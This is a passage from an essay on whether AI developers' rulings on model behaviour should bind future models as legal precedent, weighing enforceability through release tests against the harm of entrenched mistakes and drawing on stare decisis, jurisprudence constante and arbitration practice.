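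Binding rulings would also be easy to enforce. A developer could turn each ruling into a test, run all the tests on every new model and delay release until the model passed. OpenAI already tests models against its Spec, but its published account does not make passing a condition of release. Businesses could rely on such rulings too. A company that had built a medical product around a ruling on drug doses would know that the next version of the model would not change the answer without notice.

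The first argument against binding precedent is that a mistake would do more harm. A bad UDRP decision deprives one registrant of a domain name, and the next panel can refuse to follow it. A bad binding ruling would affect every similar conversation at once, and no model could depart from it. Caputo cites Hart's explanation that rules for the future go wrong because their makers know too little about the facts to come and have not fully decided what they want. Both are especially true of AI developers, who rule on uses that people have only begun to invent.

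Making a ruling binding also does not settle which cases it covers. If the Spec's tobacco example bound every OpenAI model, OpenAI's staff would still have to decide whether it covered an essay against vaccines. Courts handle this by distinguishing cases, but a model that could distinguish cases freely would have much of the discretion the binding rule was meant to remove.

It is also unclear whom a developer's binding rulings would bind, since the developer can retrain the model or rewrite the rulings, as Meta can rewrite its content rules. A promise to follow its own rulings would constrain the developer only if the promise were hard to break, for instance because it had to publish its reasons for each reversal or get approval from people outside the company.

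Edits by He and colleagues suggest that models can apply a short prohibition almost uniformly, so binding rulings suit the hard constraints, where a single inconsistent answer may do serious harm. For requests that call for judgment, a developer could let rulings persuade at first and bind only once a consistent line of them existed. Caputo mentions a 1929 article in which Robert Henry argued, for much the same reason, that jurisprudence constante might be a better form of precedent than stare decisis. A developer would then have to count the deciders as well as the decisions, as Kaufmann-Kohler did for the Argentine necessity awards, and treat ten rulings by copies of one model as one.
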